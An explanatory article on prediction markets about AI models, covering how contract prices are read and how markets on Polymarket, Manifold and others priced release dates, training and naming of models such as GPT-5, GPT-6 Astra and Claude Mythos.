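# Prediction markets on AI models: release dates, training, parameter counts and chess

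## What are prediction markets on AI models, and how is a price read?

A prediction market is an exchange where people buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if a given event happens. Since late 2022, some of these contracts have concerned artificial intelligence, with questions such as when a laboratory will release its next model, whether it has started to train one, how large a model is, and how well it plays chess. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023), a forecasting column by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives an early picture of these markets, showing several side by side.

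The price of one had dropped a few days earlier, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the company was not training GPT-5, the expected successor to its language model GPT-4, and would not do so for some time. (ForkLog reported the denial on 17 April in *Sam Altman disputes reports that GPT-5 is being trained* (2023).) Alexander gathered from the new price that forecasters did not expect a long break. Another market gave a 34% chance that language models would get much better at chess within five years, and Alexander thought the true chance was lower. Nobody outside OpenAI could say who had won a third market, on the size of GPT-4. The model had come out about a month after trading opened, but OpenAI had not published its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts and whose count is a common measure of a model's size.

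### From purchase to payout

Here, a YES contract pays $1 if the stated event happens and nothing if it does not, so the chess figure of 34% corresponds to a price of 34 cents. A NO contract pays $1 if the event does not happen and costs 66 cents.

Suppose a trader thinks the chance is really 50% and buys 100 YES contracts for $34. If the models improve as much as the question demands, whoever decides the outcome resolves the market YES and she receives $100, a gain of $66. If they don't, she receives nothing and has lost her $34, which is also the most she can lose. By her own estimate the two cases are equally likely, so her expected gain is

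0.50 × $66 − 0.50 × $34 = $16,

or 16 cents a contract. More generally, someone who believes in a probability *p* and pays a price *q* expects to gain *p* − *q* on each contract. That is an average over many such bets. On this one she has, by her own reckoning, an even chance of losing the whole stake.

Someone has to take the other side of the buyer's trade. A person who puts the chance at 20% values a NO contract at 80 cents, so he is willing to pay 66 cents for one. Both traders expect a profit, and at least one of them is mistaken. On the exchange Polymarket, their two orders create the contracts. According to the exchange's documentation, when an offer for YES and an offer for NO add up to $1, the system turns that dollar into one contract of each kind. The loser's stake pays the winner, and the site does not bet against anyone. The buyer also doesn't have to wait five years. If the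 price reaches 45 cents next month, she can sell and keep 11 cents a contract.

Her buying raises the price because other traders offer only so many contracts at 34 cents. Suppose the next cheapest offers are at 38, 45 and 52. She still expects a gain at 38 and 45, so she buys those too if she has the money, and stops at 52. The cheapest YES contract now costs about what she thinks it is worth, and the price will stay there until someone who disagrees starts selling. News also moves the price through trading. Traders who lowered their estimates after Altman's remark had a reason to sell at the old price, and their selling caused the drop Alexander saw.

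### Why the price is only a rough probability

People usually read the price of a claim that pays $1 if an event happens as the market's probability for that event, as Astral Codex Ten's *Prediction Market FAQ* does. This is a decent first approximation, but it is inaccurate in several ways, some of which matter a good deal for questions about AI.

A price depends on how much money traders put behind their beliefs, not on how many people hold them. The Independent's *Trump administration backs Kalshi, Polymarket as states move to ban prediction markets* (2026) makes an understandable mistake when it explains prices as roughly the percentage of customers who believe the event will happen. A contract can trade at 34 cents when every trader thinks the event unlikely. A few accounts supply most of the money. According to a Bloomberg analysis that PYMNTS's *Most Polymarket Users Lose Money as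 Top Accounts Win Big* summarises, 5% of Polymarket's wallets accounted for 75% of its trading volume. Pew Research Center (2026) followed 11,989 Polymarket accounts for six weeks in May and June 2026 and found that the typical user made 46 trades, with an average trade worth $6.50. One person who bets $10,000 puts in as much money as about 1,500 trades of that size. Whether that influence is good or bad depends on why the person is so confident.

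The displayed price may also be one at which nobody can trade. Polymarket normally shows the midpoint between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell. If those offers are 34 and 40 cents, the site shows 37%, but a new buyer pays 40 cents and a new seller gets 34. Traders whose estimates fall inside that gap have no reason to accept either offer, so the price doesn't reflect their differences of opinion. If the gap is wider than 10 cents, the site shows the price of the last trade instead, which may be out of date in a quiet market. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, an analysis of Polymarket's order book, makes the general point that prices reflect less of what traders know when trading costs more.

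Prices on long-dated questions are harder to interpret because buyers give up interest while their money is locked up. A savings account at 4% a year turns 34 cents into 41 over five years, and 66 cents into 80. Buying YES at 34 cents on a five-year question therefore makes sense only for someone who thinks the chance is above 41%, and buying NO at 66 cents only for someone who thinks it is below 20%. Everyone in between does better by staying out, unless they hope to sell early or the exchange pays interest on the stake. A long-dated price of 34 cents is thus compatible with a wide range of reasonable estimates. For a question about next month, the effect is tiny.

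People also trade for reasons other than having a better estimate. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* of March 2026 quotes an essay by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, on who is willing to lose money to well-informed traders. Buterin names naive traders with bad opinions, sponsors who subsidise a market because they want the information, and hedgers, who use the market as insurance. Hedgers distort a price even when they are rational. A small software firm that a new OpenAI model would put out of business might pay 40 cents for a release contract that it thinks is worth 35, just as a homeowner pays more for fire insurance than the expected damage.

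A contract pays according to its resolution, the formal decision on which outcome occurred, rather than the event itself. In an example from the same column, a Manifold market implied a 59% chance that observers would consider the 2026 American midterm elections free and fair, while a similar question on Metaculus stood at 92%. The Metaculus rules allowed YES even if observers noted isolated problems, though Alexander was not sure that this wording explained the gap. Anyone who quoted either number without the resolution criteria, the written rules for what counts as YES, would have misinformed their readers.

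### Exchanges, play money and forecasting platforms

The sites that host questions about AI models differ in what traders lose when they are wrong and in who may post questions. Traders on Polymarket and Kalshi bet real money. Polymarket, founded in New York in 2020, quotes its prices in USDC, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. It barred Americans from its main exchange after a clash with regulators in 2022. According to Bloomberg Government's *Polymarket Seeks CFTC Blessing to Bring Main Exchange Back to US* (2026), it was still discussing an end to that ban in April 2026 with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that oversees such contracts. Polymarket has a separate exchange for Americans, which by May had dropped its invitation codes but still ran only on Apple's mobile devices, as O'Boyle (2026) reported in *Polymarket US Finally Fully Live Without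 Waitlist, Six Months After Test Launch*. Kalshi has had CFTC approval and American customers since 2021 (Fortune, 2025).

Customers of these two exchanges can propose questions but do not write them. Polymarket's *Can I create my own market?* asks for a title, a source that would settle the question and evidence that people want to trade it. Kalshi checks suggestions for compliance with CFTC rules and for how easily someone could manipulate the result. Kalshi's *Where markets come from?* says that most suggestions fail, in part because a reputable source must be able to determine the outcome. A question on an unpublished parameter count would have difficulty meeting that condition. A Contracts Team drafts the formal terms for suggestions that pass. Polymarket may become more permissive. In July 2026 one of its employees posted that user-created markets were coming next, as It's Not Gambling's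 *The Right to Ask a Question* reported, but this was only an announced intention.

The legal position of both companies was still unsettled at the end of 2026. The dispute is over sport and has little to do with AI. Sport makes up about 90% of Kalshi's volume and half of Polymarket's, according to The Independent. Several states regard the sports contracts as unlicensed gambling. The CFTC claims sole authority, and in November it told platforms to serve the whole country. *CFTC Directs Prediction Markets To Stop Geo-Blocking Users* (Keely, 2026) described this as awkward for companies under state court orders to block some contracts. On 4 December the commission approved a final rule that limits contracts on terrorism, assassination, war and gaming, according to *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule* (The Block, 2026). The rule, due to take effect 60 days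 later, does not list language models. If the exchanges are defeated in court over sport, they could still lose customers in whole states, and the AI markets would lose those traders too.

Manifold, which opened in December 2021, uses a play-money currency called mana (Ṁ) that cannot be turned back into cash. Any user can write a question, trade on it and then decide the result without a moderator. James Grugett, one of the founders, recalled that nearly everyone who heard this plan at the start thought it was crazy. For a while Manifold also ran sweepstakes, a legal way around the restrictions on election and sports markets, but it shut them down in early 2025. In a letter to investors, it said that few people had used them and that Kalshi was better placed now that regulation had loosened. It also said that it aimed to become the leading site for AI forecasting and that many of its active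 users worked at firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people from Manifold, Stephen Grugett and Ian Philips, have since announced MNX, a separate cryptocurrency exchange for real-money contracts on AI.

Some people are unimpressed by mana prices. In *Manifold Markets isn't very good*, a user with an unbroken run of about 400 days on the site granted it value only as "a weird form of social media". A careless bet there does lose only mana, which can't be spent elsewhere. But because anyone can create a question, Manifold has questions that no exchange's legal team would bother to certify, including a large share of those about AI models.

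Metaculus states in its FAQ that it is not a prediction market. Users enter probabilities without trading or staking anything, and the site publishes the median, giving more weight to recent forecasts. Forecasters build a public record of accuracy and can win cash in tournaments. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* offered a $10,000 prize pool and admitted bots. Any logged-in user may propose a question, and moderators select and edit the proposals. A forecaster who is very sure counts no more than one who is guessing, so a 34% forecast on Metaculus is not equivalent to a 34-cent price on Polymarket. Metaculus can also ask directly for a date, letting forecasters spread their probability across possible dates, whereas an exchange would need a separate contract for every deadline.

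### What settles a question about an AI model

Questions about AI models differ in how anyone will ever learn the answer. A release is a public event. In November 2024, Manifold's *OpenAI* page listed "Will GPT-5 be released before 2025?" at 7%. Traders did not know the company's schedule, but they knew the answer would be public by New Year, barring a dispute over what counts as a release.

AI companies train their models in private, so outsiders depend on announcements and leaks to learn about it. Manifold's market *Will we find out by 2026 that OpenAI abandoned an attempt to train GPT-5* resolves YES if a reputable news source indicates that OpenAI began such a run and gave it up. An abandoned run that stayed secret would not count, so the price combines the chance that OpenAI abandoned a run with the chance that a reputable news source reports it.

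A parameter count gives traders no event to wait for. The developer sets the number when it fixes the model's design, some employees know it, and the company may never publish it. Manifold's *Will GPT-5 have over 100 trillion parameters?* stood at 15% in April 2025. It resolves N/A, which cancels the market and returns the stakes, if OpenAI ceases to exist or has not released GPT-5 by 2030. Manifold's *Will GPT-4 be trained (roughly) compute-optimally using the best-known scaling laws* is about whether OpenAI struck the best balance between the model's size and the amount of text it learned from. This market is harder to settle because both numbers are secret. One trader suspected that only people inside OpenAI knew the best scaling laws, and another asked whether the market would stay open until the answer came out.

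Chess questions belong to a different group because someone must run a test to answer them. Once a model is on sale, anyone can play games against it and publish the moves, even if the developer discloses nothing. The rules have to specify which model, which opponents, how many games and whether the model may use a chess engine. The 34% of April 2023 therefore combined an estimate of how good language models would become with an estimate of how the person settling the question would choose to measure them.

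## How well did markets foresee when new models would be released?

Release dates offer the cleanest test of prediction markets on AI because the answer eventually becomes public. But how useful a price is depends heavily on its timing. A contract at 93 cents on the afternoon of a launch adds little to what the technology press has already reported. Three months ahead, when outsiders have no official date, a contract at 60 cents is much more useful, provided that such contracts pay out about 60% of the time.

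Between the releases of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, traders mostly predicted the right week once a leak or an executive's comments had narrowed down the date. Forecasts made further ahead were uneven. Traders expected one OpenAI model in May or June, but it came out in July, and they gave an Anthropic launch an 11% chance less than four weeks before it happened.

### GPT-4 and a remark in Germany

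Manifold's users were betting on GPT-4's launch date by the end of 2022. *How well did Manifold predict GPT-4?*, a review that one of the site's employees wrote just after the launch, describes how the market's price moved. Traders first expected a quick release, then grew less confident as the new year started. The price spiked in February, when Microsoft released a chatbot for its search engine Bing and people speculated that it ran on GPT-4.

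The spike made sense because, if Microsoft was already serving GPT-4 to the public, OpenAI had finished the model and had little left to do but announce it. The Bing chatbot was in fact GPT-4, as OpenAI and Microsoft knew. But the price in a separate Manifold market on this question hovered between 50% and 60%, even though traders could read what users had found and compare the chatbot's answers with those of older models.

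On 9 March 2023 Andreas Braun, the chief technology officer of Microsoft Germany, mentioned at a German business event on AI that GPT-4's release was imminent. The launch-date market jumped, and OpenAI released the model five days later. Traders deserve some credit for noticing the remark, but they got the forecast from Braun. The market had also seen strong YES bets in February, which the Manifold employee suspected came from insiders. However, one person who claimed to have inside knowledge bet everything on a date that OpenAI then apparently missed.

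### GPT-5 and its missed deadlines

GPT-5 took much longer, and for more than two years after GPT-4's release, NO was the correct bet on every deadline. Manifold's traders had adjusted to this by November 2024, so they gave GPT-5 a 7% chance of being released before the new year. In February 2025 OpenAI instead released GPT-4.5, which Polymarket's rules explicitly said did not count as GPT-5.

By the summer of 2025, press reports suggested that GPT-5 would launch around the middle of the year, but Manifold's *GPT-5 launches before July 31, 2025?* (2025) stood at 19% on 13 July. The market attracted 85 traders and resolved NO on 2 August. Polymarket's contract with the same deadline had 2,508 traders and a volume of about $2 million, according to Struct, a site that displays Polymarket's trading records. Struct lists a volume of $872,000 for another contract, on a release by 5 August, and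 that deadline also passed without a launch.

Before GPT-5's release, Altman had given traders new hints on Theo Von's podcast and on X, and details had leaked to the press. Digital Money Box's *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week* reported a 75% chance, and rising, of release by Sunday 10 August. OpenAI released the model on Thursday 7 August, so anyone who had bought a contract at 75 cents made a 25-cent profit within days.

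The remaining doubt was reasonable, even though the bet looks like easy money in hindsight. Evans noted in *10 August* that OpenAI had two big launches that week, GPT-5 and its first open models since 2019. A rumour that the company was about to release something important could have been accurate but about the other launch.

Volume per trader was higher close to the launch. The 10 August contract drew about $3 million from 1,481 traders, according to Struct, or roughly $2,000 each, compared with $800 for the July deadline. Polymarket also listed much smaller contracts on single days. Struct gives volumes of $245,000 for 6 August, the day before the launch, and $130,000 for 8 August, the day after.

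Even those modest figures overstate how much forecasting there was, because volume includes trades made when hardly anyone can have doubted the answer. The last 25 trades in the 8 August contract all took place with YES at 0.3 cents or less. In one, a trader paid about $4,290 for NO contracts at 99.8 cents each, to earn less than $9. In another, a trader bought 5,000 YES contracts for $9.98 as a long shot.

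### How to read a date ladder

In spring 2026, Polymarket offered a date ladder for the release of GPT-5.5, a set of contracts on the same event with successive deadlines. A release by 23 April is also a release by 30 April, so the later contract can never be worth less than the earlier one. The difference between their prices is the chance traders give to a release from 24 to 30 April.

Miller (2026), in *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks*, gives the prices on 23 April, which turned out to be the day GPT-5.5 launched. YES cost 93 cents for release by that date, 98.9 cents for release by 30 April and 99.4 cents for release by 30 June. Miller's short market note includes no chart or trading record, so these prices are better treated as a worked example than as established history.

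Subtracting 93 from 98.9 leaves 5.9% for the week from 24 to 30 April. That sounds negligible, but traders had only 7% left for all the days after 23 April. Someone who stayed up until midnight without seeing a launch should therefore have put the chance of one in the following week at

(98.9 − 93) / (100 − 93) = 5.9 / 7 ≈ 84%.

More generally, let *P*₁ be the price of the earlier contract and *P*₂ the price of the later one, both as fractions of a dollar. The chance of a release between the two deadlines is *P*₂ − *P*₁. Given no release by the earlier deadline, the chance is (*P*₂ − *P*₁) / (1 − *P*₁).

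A trader can bet on the 5.9%. Suppose she buys YES for 30 April at 98.9 cents and NO for 23 April at 7 cents, spending $1.059 in all. If the launch comes by the 23rd, her YES contract pays $1. If it comes after the 30th, her NO contract pays $1. If it comes in between, both pay. She gets at least $1 back in every case, so the other 5.9 cents is in effect a bet that pays $1 if the launch falls between the two dates.

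The same pair of trades keeps later deadlines in a ladder from being priced below earlier ones. If the 30 April contract slipped to 90 cents while the 23 April contract stayed at 93, buying Yes on 30 April and No on 23 April would cost 97 cents and pay at least a dollar. Traders would buy the pair until the gap closed. In practice, they have to pay the asking price for both contracts, so small inconsistencies can persist.

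The 84% is sensitive to small price changes because it comes from dividing by a remainder of only 7 points. If the 30 April contract had been one cent lower, the result would have been 70%. According to Miller, $930 was enough to move the 23 April price by five points, most of the gap between the two contracts. One can safely conclude little more than that traders expected any delay to be short.

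Miller gives prices from before a leak from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, suggested that the launch was close. A release by 23 April was priced at 64% a week earlier, and a release by 30 April had an earlier price of 89%. If both prices date from the same day, traders saw a 25% chance of a release in the week after 23 April and an 11% chance of anything later. After the leak, the 23 April contract rose by 29 points, about 19 of them from the following week and 10 from later dates. Traders had already been fairly confident of a release in April, so the leak mainly persuaded them that OpenAI would not wait another week.

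### A late model and an early one

A week after GPT-5.5 came out, people were betting on when GPT-5.6 would be released. Around 1 May 2026, Orrery, a site that tracks Polymarket's prices, showed YES at 22 cents for release by 15 May (*GPT-5.6 released by May 15, 2026?*, 2026), 49 cents for 22 May, 74 cents for 30 June and 79 cents for 31 July.

The same subtraction shows that traders gave 27 points to the week after 15 May, 25 to the rest of May and June, and 5 to July, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6. Knowing in advance that there would be no launch by the end of June would not have helped much. Traders had given 26 points to everything after June, including the 5 for July, so a reader would still have put July at about 19%.

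These prices probably didn't come from a view of OpenAI's plans, since it is hard to think of one that would produce this pattern. The contracts for 30 June and 31 July had risen by 14 and 11.5 points within a day, each on less than $800 of trading, while the two May contracts had not moved in the previous 24 hours. The differences between fresh and stale prices like these reflect the errors in both.

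About a week before the end of June, traders still gave an OpenAI release that month close to even odds. On 23 June, YES in Orrery's *Will OpenAI release a new frontier model on or before June 30* was at 15 cents, down from 47.5 cents a day earlier. This market was thin too, with $725 of trading in 24 hours and about $390 available to trade against. Orrery marks any market with less than $1,000 available as illiquid and warns that its price is unreliable.

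With Anthropic's Claude Mythos, traders erred in the opposite direction. A data leak revealed the model's existence on 26 March 2026, and Anthropic confirmed that it was testing Mythos with early users. By mid-May people had traded $365,558 on Polymarket's *Claude Mythos released by…?* (2026), which put the chance of release by 30 June at 11%. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which Polymarket's rules described as a Mythos-class model (reproduced in Orrery, 2026). According to Struct, a separate contract on a Mythos model's release by 9 June stood at 100% the next day, with $1.21 million traded.

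An 11% event should happen about one time in nine, so a single surprise doesn't prove that the price was bad. Thin trading is a weak explanation for the low price, since the 30 June contract alone had $90,560 in trading volume. The wording may explain it better. The May contract required a release of "Claude Mythos" or of a model confirmed to be the same one, and Fable 5 had a different name. A trader who expected Anthropic to launch something very similar under another name had good reason not to buy.

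Traders were less dismissive the next time, giving a 45% chance on 21 August to another Mythos-class release by 9 September. Claude Fable 5.1 was on sale by 3 September, when *GPT‑6 Astra* (Willison, 2026) compared its price with that of OpenAI's new model. If Fable 5.1 counted as Mythos-class, traders who bought at 45 cents more than doubled their money.

### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 has the longest run of prices before a launch. On 25 April 2026, more than four months ahead, Orrery's *Will GPT-6 be released by September 30, 2026?* (2026) listed YES at 57 cents, down 20.5 cents from a week earlier. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 that week, and traders presumably took this to mean that the company would spend more of the year on intermediate versions. 商傳媒's *OpenAI新AI模型數週內問世？* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, puts the July peak for the same deadline at about 78%.

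On 1 August OpenAI disclosed a model named Astra, which it called its "next major model", and Polymarket opened a ladder of release-date markets on it that afternoon. Six days later OpenAI said that early tests could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the most serious level in its safety framework, and that it was slowing the release. A copy of Polymarket's *OpenAI’s Astra released by…?* (2026) from 14 August shows the prices one week after that announcement and twenty days before the launch. The last two columns of the table are derived from these prices.

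| Deadline | Price of YES | Chance of release since the previous deadline | The same chance, if there has been no earlier release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 August | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 31 August | 13% | 12% | 12% |
| 15 September | 40% | 27% | 31% |
| 30 September | 78% | 38% | 63% |
| 31 October | 89% | 11% | 50% |

The remaining 11% covers a later release or none at all. Traders thought the second half of September was the most likely time, at 38%. If that 38% is spread evenly over the fifteen days, the chance that the model would already be out reached 50% at about 19 September. OpenAI began to release the model on 3 September, in a window that traders had given a 27% chance.

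The percentages in the last column cover windows of different lengths, so they aren't directly comparable. October's 50% covers 31 days, or about 2% a day, while the 63% for late September comes to more than 6% a day. Traders apparently reasoned that if OpenAI had not released Astra by the end of September, something had gone wrong and the wait could be long.

By 19 August the picture had changed. 商傳媒, relaying Yahoo Finance, gave 59% for 15 September and 72% for the end of the month. The nearer contract had thus gained 19 points while the further one had lost 6, and the second half of September had shrunk from 38 points to 13. Traders now thought it more likely that OpenAI would either launch soon or keep the model back for longer. (The prices may be slightly older than the article.)

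Traders on another exchange, Myriad, did even better. Roughly two weeks ahead, they gave about a 39% chance to a release between 31 August and 6 September, and the model was released that week. The article also reports 31% for 30 September on Myriad, presumably from a question that divided the dates differently. A 39% chance for a single week is a much more precise forecast than 72% for "by the end of September".

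Some contracts depended on a model's name as well as its release date. YES on Orrery's *Will GPT-6 be released by September 15, 2026?* was at 21 cents on 15 August, a day after the Astra contract with the same deadline was at 40. If both prices were reasonable, traders saw only about an even chance that a model released in time would be called GPT-6. OpenAI named it GPT-6 Astra, so the cheaper contract was a bargain. Few people could have profited much from spotting this, because only $10.64 had been traded on the contract in a day.

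Astra's release was also gradual. On 3 September OpenAI gave access to a limited set of organisations and, in a statement Willison quotes, promised it to ChatGPT subscribers "over the coming days". Buyers of the 31 August contract had already lost. Polymarket did not count private access as a release, so buyers of the 15 September contract needed OpenAI to give subscribers access by that date.

### Early prices and late money

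Long-range prices can look more accurate than they are, because most deadlines pass without a release. Polymarket may list a dozen dates before a model comes out. In mid-May 2026, the price on Polymarket's *Gemini 4.0 released by June 30, 2026?* implied a 9% chance that Google's next major model would meet that deadline. That low price was in the right direction, since people were still betting on the launch on 3 August, when Orrery's *Gemini 4.0 released by August 31, 2026?* stood at 14 cents, down from 41 the day before.

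But someone who knew nothing about Google and always bet on delay would also have been right about June. They would have been right about GPT-5 before 2025 and in July 2025, and about GPT-5.6 in May and June. To show skill months ahead, traders also have to give high prices to deadlines that developers meet. If OpenAI opened access to GPT-6 as promised, traders did this for its end-of-September deadline, which they priced at 57% in April and about 78% in July. Less than four weeks before Fable 5, they still priced Mythos at 11%.

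Part of the problem is that few people trade early. The GPT-6 contract fell 14.5 points on 25 April, a day with $141 of trading, and the Gemini 4 contract fell 27 points on a day with $521. One or two people may have caused each drop. They may have had good reasons, but a reader can't tell from the chart alone.

Even within a single ladder, much of the trading is on the nearest date. On 14 August, the contract for Astra's release by the following day had the largest volume in the ladder, $63,225, although it stood at 1% and left almost nothing to forecast. The 15 September contract, at 40%, had $13,473. Some of the difference probably arose in the first week of August, when a quick launch still looked possible. Still, a company deciding whether to plan for Astra in mid-September was relying on a contract with less than a tenth of the ladder's trading.

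Polymarket's *GPT Astra 6.1+ released by...?* (2026) is an extreme case of thin trading. It opened on 4 September, the day after Astra's launch, with YES at 29% for a successor by 31 October and 74% for one by 31 December. The total volume at that point was one dollar. Such prices shouldn't be read as a crowd's judgement, because they reflect whatever offers the first few traders happened to post.

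Better information about OpenAI's plans would not necessarily have helped early traders, because the plans could change. Someone who learned on 1 August that the company meant to release Astra by the end of the month would have bet heavily on a launch by 31 August. But on 7 August OpenAI said it was slowing the release because of the model's possible cyber capabilities, and the deadline passed without a launch.

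## What counts as a release, and can a market tell whether a model is being trained?

Whether a model launched by the deadline depends on how the contract defines a launch. AI companies rarely release a model to everyone on the same day. They may publish test results first, give selected customers access months later and open the model to subscribers after that. The released model sometimes has a different name from the one traders bet on. A trader who correctly predicts the company's plans can therefore still lose money because of the contract's wording.

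### The GPT-5 rules, clause by clause

Polymarket has reused most of the wording of its contract on a GPT-5 release by 31 July 2025 in contracts on later models. Under the rules, as Struct reproduces them, a release counts only if OpenAI makes GPT-5 available to the general public by 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time that day. An open beta (a test version anyone may try) qualifies, as does an open rolling waitlist, which anyone may join and from which the company gradually admits people. A closed beta or any other form of private access does not qualify.

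Under these rules, a release depends on who may ask for access, not on how many people have it. If OpenAI had admitted a hundred people from a waitlist open to all, holders of YES contracts would have had a good claim to their dollar, but they would have had none if it had given the model to ten thousand businesses of its own choosing. This is a strange way to measure how widely people can use a model, but outsiders can check for a sign-up page, whereas only the company knows its user numbers.

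OpenAI must also clearly announce that the public has access. Under this rule, GPT-4's release date would still be 14 March 2023, even though Microsoft's Bing chatbot was already using the model in February. Without the rule, traders would have had to argue about which model another company's product was using.

The product must be "explicitly named GPT-5" (the rules count ChatGPT-5o, for example), or people must recognise it as a successor to GPT-4, in the way that GPT-4 succeeded GPT-3. The second option protects buyers if OpenAI drops its numbering, but the rules don't specify who must recognise the successor or how large an improvement it must be. They do exclude GPT-4.5 and anything with a similar label, which prevents the most likely dispute.

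Official information from OpenAI is the primary source for resolving the market, with a consensus of credible reporting as a check. None of the difficult clauses mattered for GPT-5, because OpenAI launched a product with exactly that name to the public a week after this deadline.

### Announced, completed or available

Manifold's market with the same deadline had much less detailed criteria at first, requiring only that OpenAI officially release GPT-5. In July a trader asked what would happen if OpenAI announced the model that month but had not started giving the public access. The creator answered that people had to be able to use the product, and on 11 July Manifold added a note to the criteria saying that an announcement alone was not enough. The note changed the terms for anyone who had already bought YES expecting an announcement in July and access in August.

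According to Orrery's *GPT-5 announced in Q4 2024?*, a Polymarket contract would pay out if OpenAI announced the "completion" of GPT-5 between 1 October and 31 December 2024, even without a release. People traded $571,900 on the contract, although its rules never define completion. A developer first trains a model on a huge body of text, then trains it further to follow instructions, and then tests it. The developer could reasonably call the model complete after any of these steps.

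The rules were much stricter about sources. Only official public communications from OpenAI counted, so a remark by an employee or board member, even Altman, would not have been enough. The correct resolution would have been NO if OpenAI had made the announcement before 1 October, or if it had finished GPT-5 in November and said nothing until the launch. The contract did resolve NO, but that is no evidence of whether GPT-5 was finished.

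A model can be announced months before the public can use it, as happened with OpenAI's o3. It is one of the o-series models, which OpenAI trains to think for longer before they answer. In *When will OpenAI announce o4 (full)*, the Manifold user Bayesian accepts any official announcement that includes information about the model's capabilities, and notes that o3 would have met this standard before January 2025. Polymarket's *ChatGPT o3 released today* (2025) required public access to the full model, so partial versions such as o3-mini didn't count. OpenAI released o3 in April, according to *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* (2025), so the model would have met Bayesian's standard at least three months before Polymarket's.

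OpenAI released o4-mini on the same day, but never a full o4. Bayesian had written rules for this possibility, under which the mini version did not count. If OpenAI folded o4 into GPT-5 without announcing it separately, the answer would be NO. If it published test results for a separately trained o4, the answer would be YES, even if nobody outside the company used the model. One trader thought OpenAI had no plan to release an o4 but still put the chance at 30–40%, because the company often changes its mind. The market probability was later 1% for an announcement before September 2025 and 13% for one before December.

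These rules are unusually careful, but they can't establish whether OpenAI ever had an o4. The company may have trained one and used it to build something else, in which case the market would still resolve NO.

### Models for selected customers

The rule that private access doesn't count as a release became important in 2026, when developers began to hold back models that could help people break into computer systems. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported on 3 September that the first organisations to get Astra were in OpenAI's Daybreak Access program.

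This launch was not a release under the rules of Polymarket's Astra ladder, which repeat the GPT-5 clauses on access, although the press called it a debut. A contract with a deadline of 3 September would have resolved NO even though newspapers were reporting the launch that day. Polymarket described the September launch as a limited preview for trusted partners in the notes to its contract on Astra's successor.

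Access for paying subscribers, which OpenAI promised for the following days, would very probably have been enough to count as a release, because the rules don't require a model to be free and anyone can buy a subscription. Unlike under the GPT-5 contract, a model also counts without an announcement if the public can use it and the company's official website labels it clearly. Polymarket excludes labelling errors and placeholder text, so the name "Astra" in a menu doesn't count unless the model behind it works.

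Anthropic's Claude Mythos failed the test twice, first because the public couldn't use the model and then because the model the public could use had a different name. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but judged a public release too risky, because the model could find unknown security flaws in major operating systems. According to Polymarket's summary, only vetted partners such as Apple, Google and Cisco got access, through a program called Project Glasswing. Claude Fable 5, which the public could use in June, could still have counted if Anthropic or a consensus of credible reporting had confirmed that it was the model in the March leak. Polymarket had warned that products labelled Haiku, Sonnet or Opus would not count without such confirmation. Calling Fable 5 "Mythos-class" doesn't confirm that it was the leaked model, since a class can contain several models.

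One contract's price suggests that the doubt persisted. Orrery's *The market moved* (2026) reports that about a day before the deadline of 31 July, a contract on the release of "a Claude Mythos model" stood at 100 cents, up 13.5 cents in 24 hours. Fable 5 had been out for seven weeks by then. The price should have been close to a dollar since June if Fable 5 clearly counted, and the earlier price of about 86 cents, so near the deadline, needs another explanation if it clearly didn't. But Orrery shows no trading volume for the contract, so the lower price may just have been an old offer that nobody had withdrawn.

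Polymarket's next contract in the series had broader wording. Its rules, reproduced in Orrery (2026), accept any model that has "Mythos" in its official name or that Anthropic officially describes as Mythos-class "or similar". These rules would have covered Fable 5, but they also mean that a phrase in Anthropic's publicity can decide how the contract resolves.

Even Polymarket does not use the word "release" consistently. Another of its contracts was on whether Anthropic would restore access to Claude Mythos 5, which the company had suspended for all customers on 12 June after a US government directive. According to the description in Orrery (2026), Anthropic had "released" that model to approved partners in April. Access of this kind did not count as a release on the Mythos date ladder.

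### Bets on a name

Two contracts that both sound like bets on OpenAI's next model can count different releases. Polymarket's *When will GPT-5.6 be released* covers later numbers such as GPT-5.7, small and cheap variants, specialised models for programming or transcription, and the o-series, but excludes GPT-6. The question listed in Accrue's *What day will OpenAI release a new frontier model* covers the o-series and a new flagship under any name, but excludes small and specialised versions. If OpenAI had released only a GPT-5.6 mini, only the first contract would have paid. If it had skipped straight to GPT-6, only the second would have paid, and buyers of the first would have lost because OpenAI moved faster than they had predicted.

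A lot of money can depend on such definitions. Accrue lists $10.1 million of trading on the frontier-model question, $9.2 million of it on 11 December alone.

The wording also helps explain why, in mid-August 2026, the contract on GPT-6 cost 21 cents while the one on Astra, with the same mid-September deadline, cost 40. Polymarket's rules for a GPT-6 contract that Struct lists for the end of September still allowed for a recognised successor to GPT-5. OpenAI had called Astra its next major model, so if the mid-September contract had the same rules, buyers could win if OpenAI chose the name GPT-6 or if Astra was accepted as GPT-5's successor under another name. The lower price suggests that traders doubted Astra would be accepted under another name. Their caution was understandable, since they might have had to argue the point against people who had bet the other way.

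Some markets depend only on a model's name. Manifold's *Will OpenAI release a model called GPT-5o in 2026?* stood at 2%, and a commenter pointed out that GPT-5.5 would not count. With only seven traders, Manifold's *Which Model numbers will OpenAI release as a flagship* stood at 66% for a 5.6 and 10% for a 5.9. Under its rules, added words such as "mini" or "codex" are ignored unless the short form becomes what everybody calls the model, as with the "o" in 4o. Questions like these are forecasts of OpenAI's branding. They should be easy to settle, but even the basic facts can be unclear. For example, the second market's own list of past flagships includes o4.

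### The abandoned run that may never have existed

Training has no equivalent of launch day. Engineers start a run on the company's own or rented computers. They may stop it, restart it from a saved copy or change the data halfway through, and the company can decide on a product name after seeing the result. Outsiders learn about this through official statements and leaks, usually late. For example, OpenAI said only at Astra's launch that the model's training was its largest run ever, on more than 100,000 GPUs (the processors used for this work) at its Stargate site in Texas, Axios reported. A market on whether such a run was in progress would have needed that information earlier.

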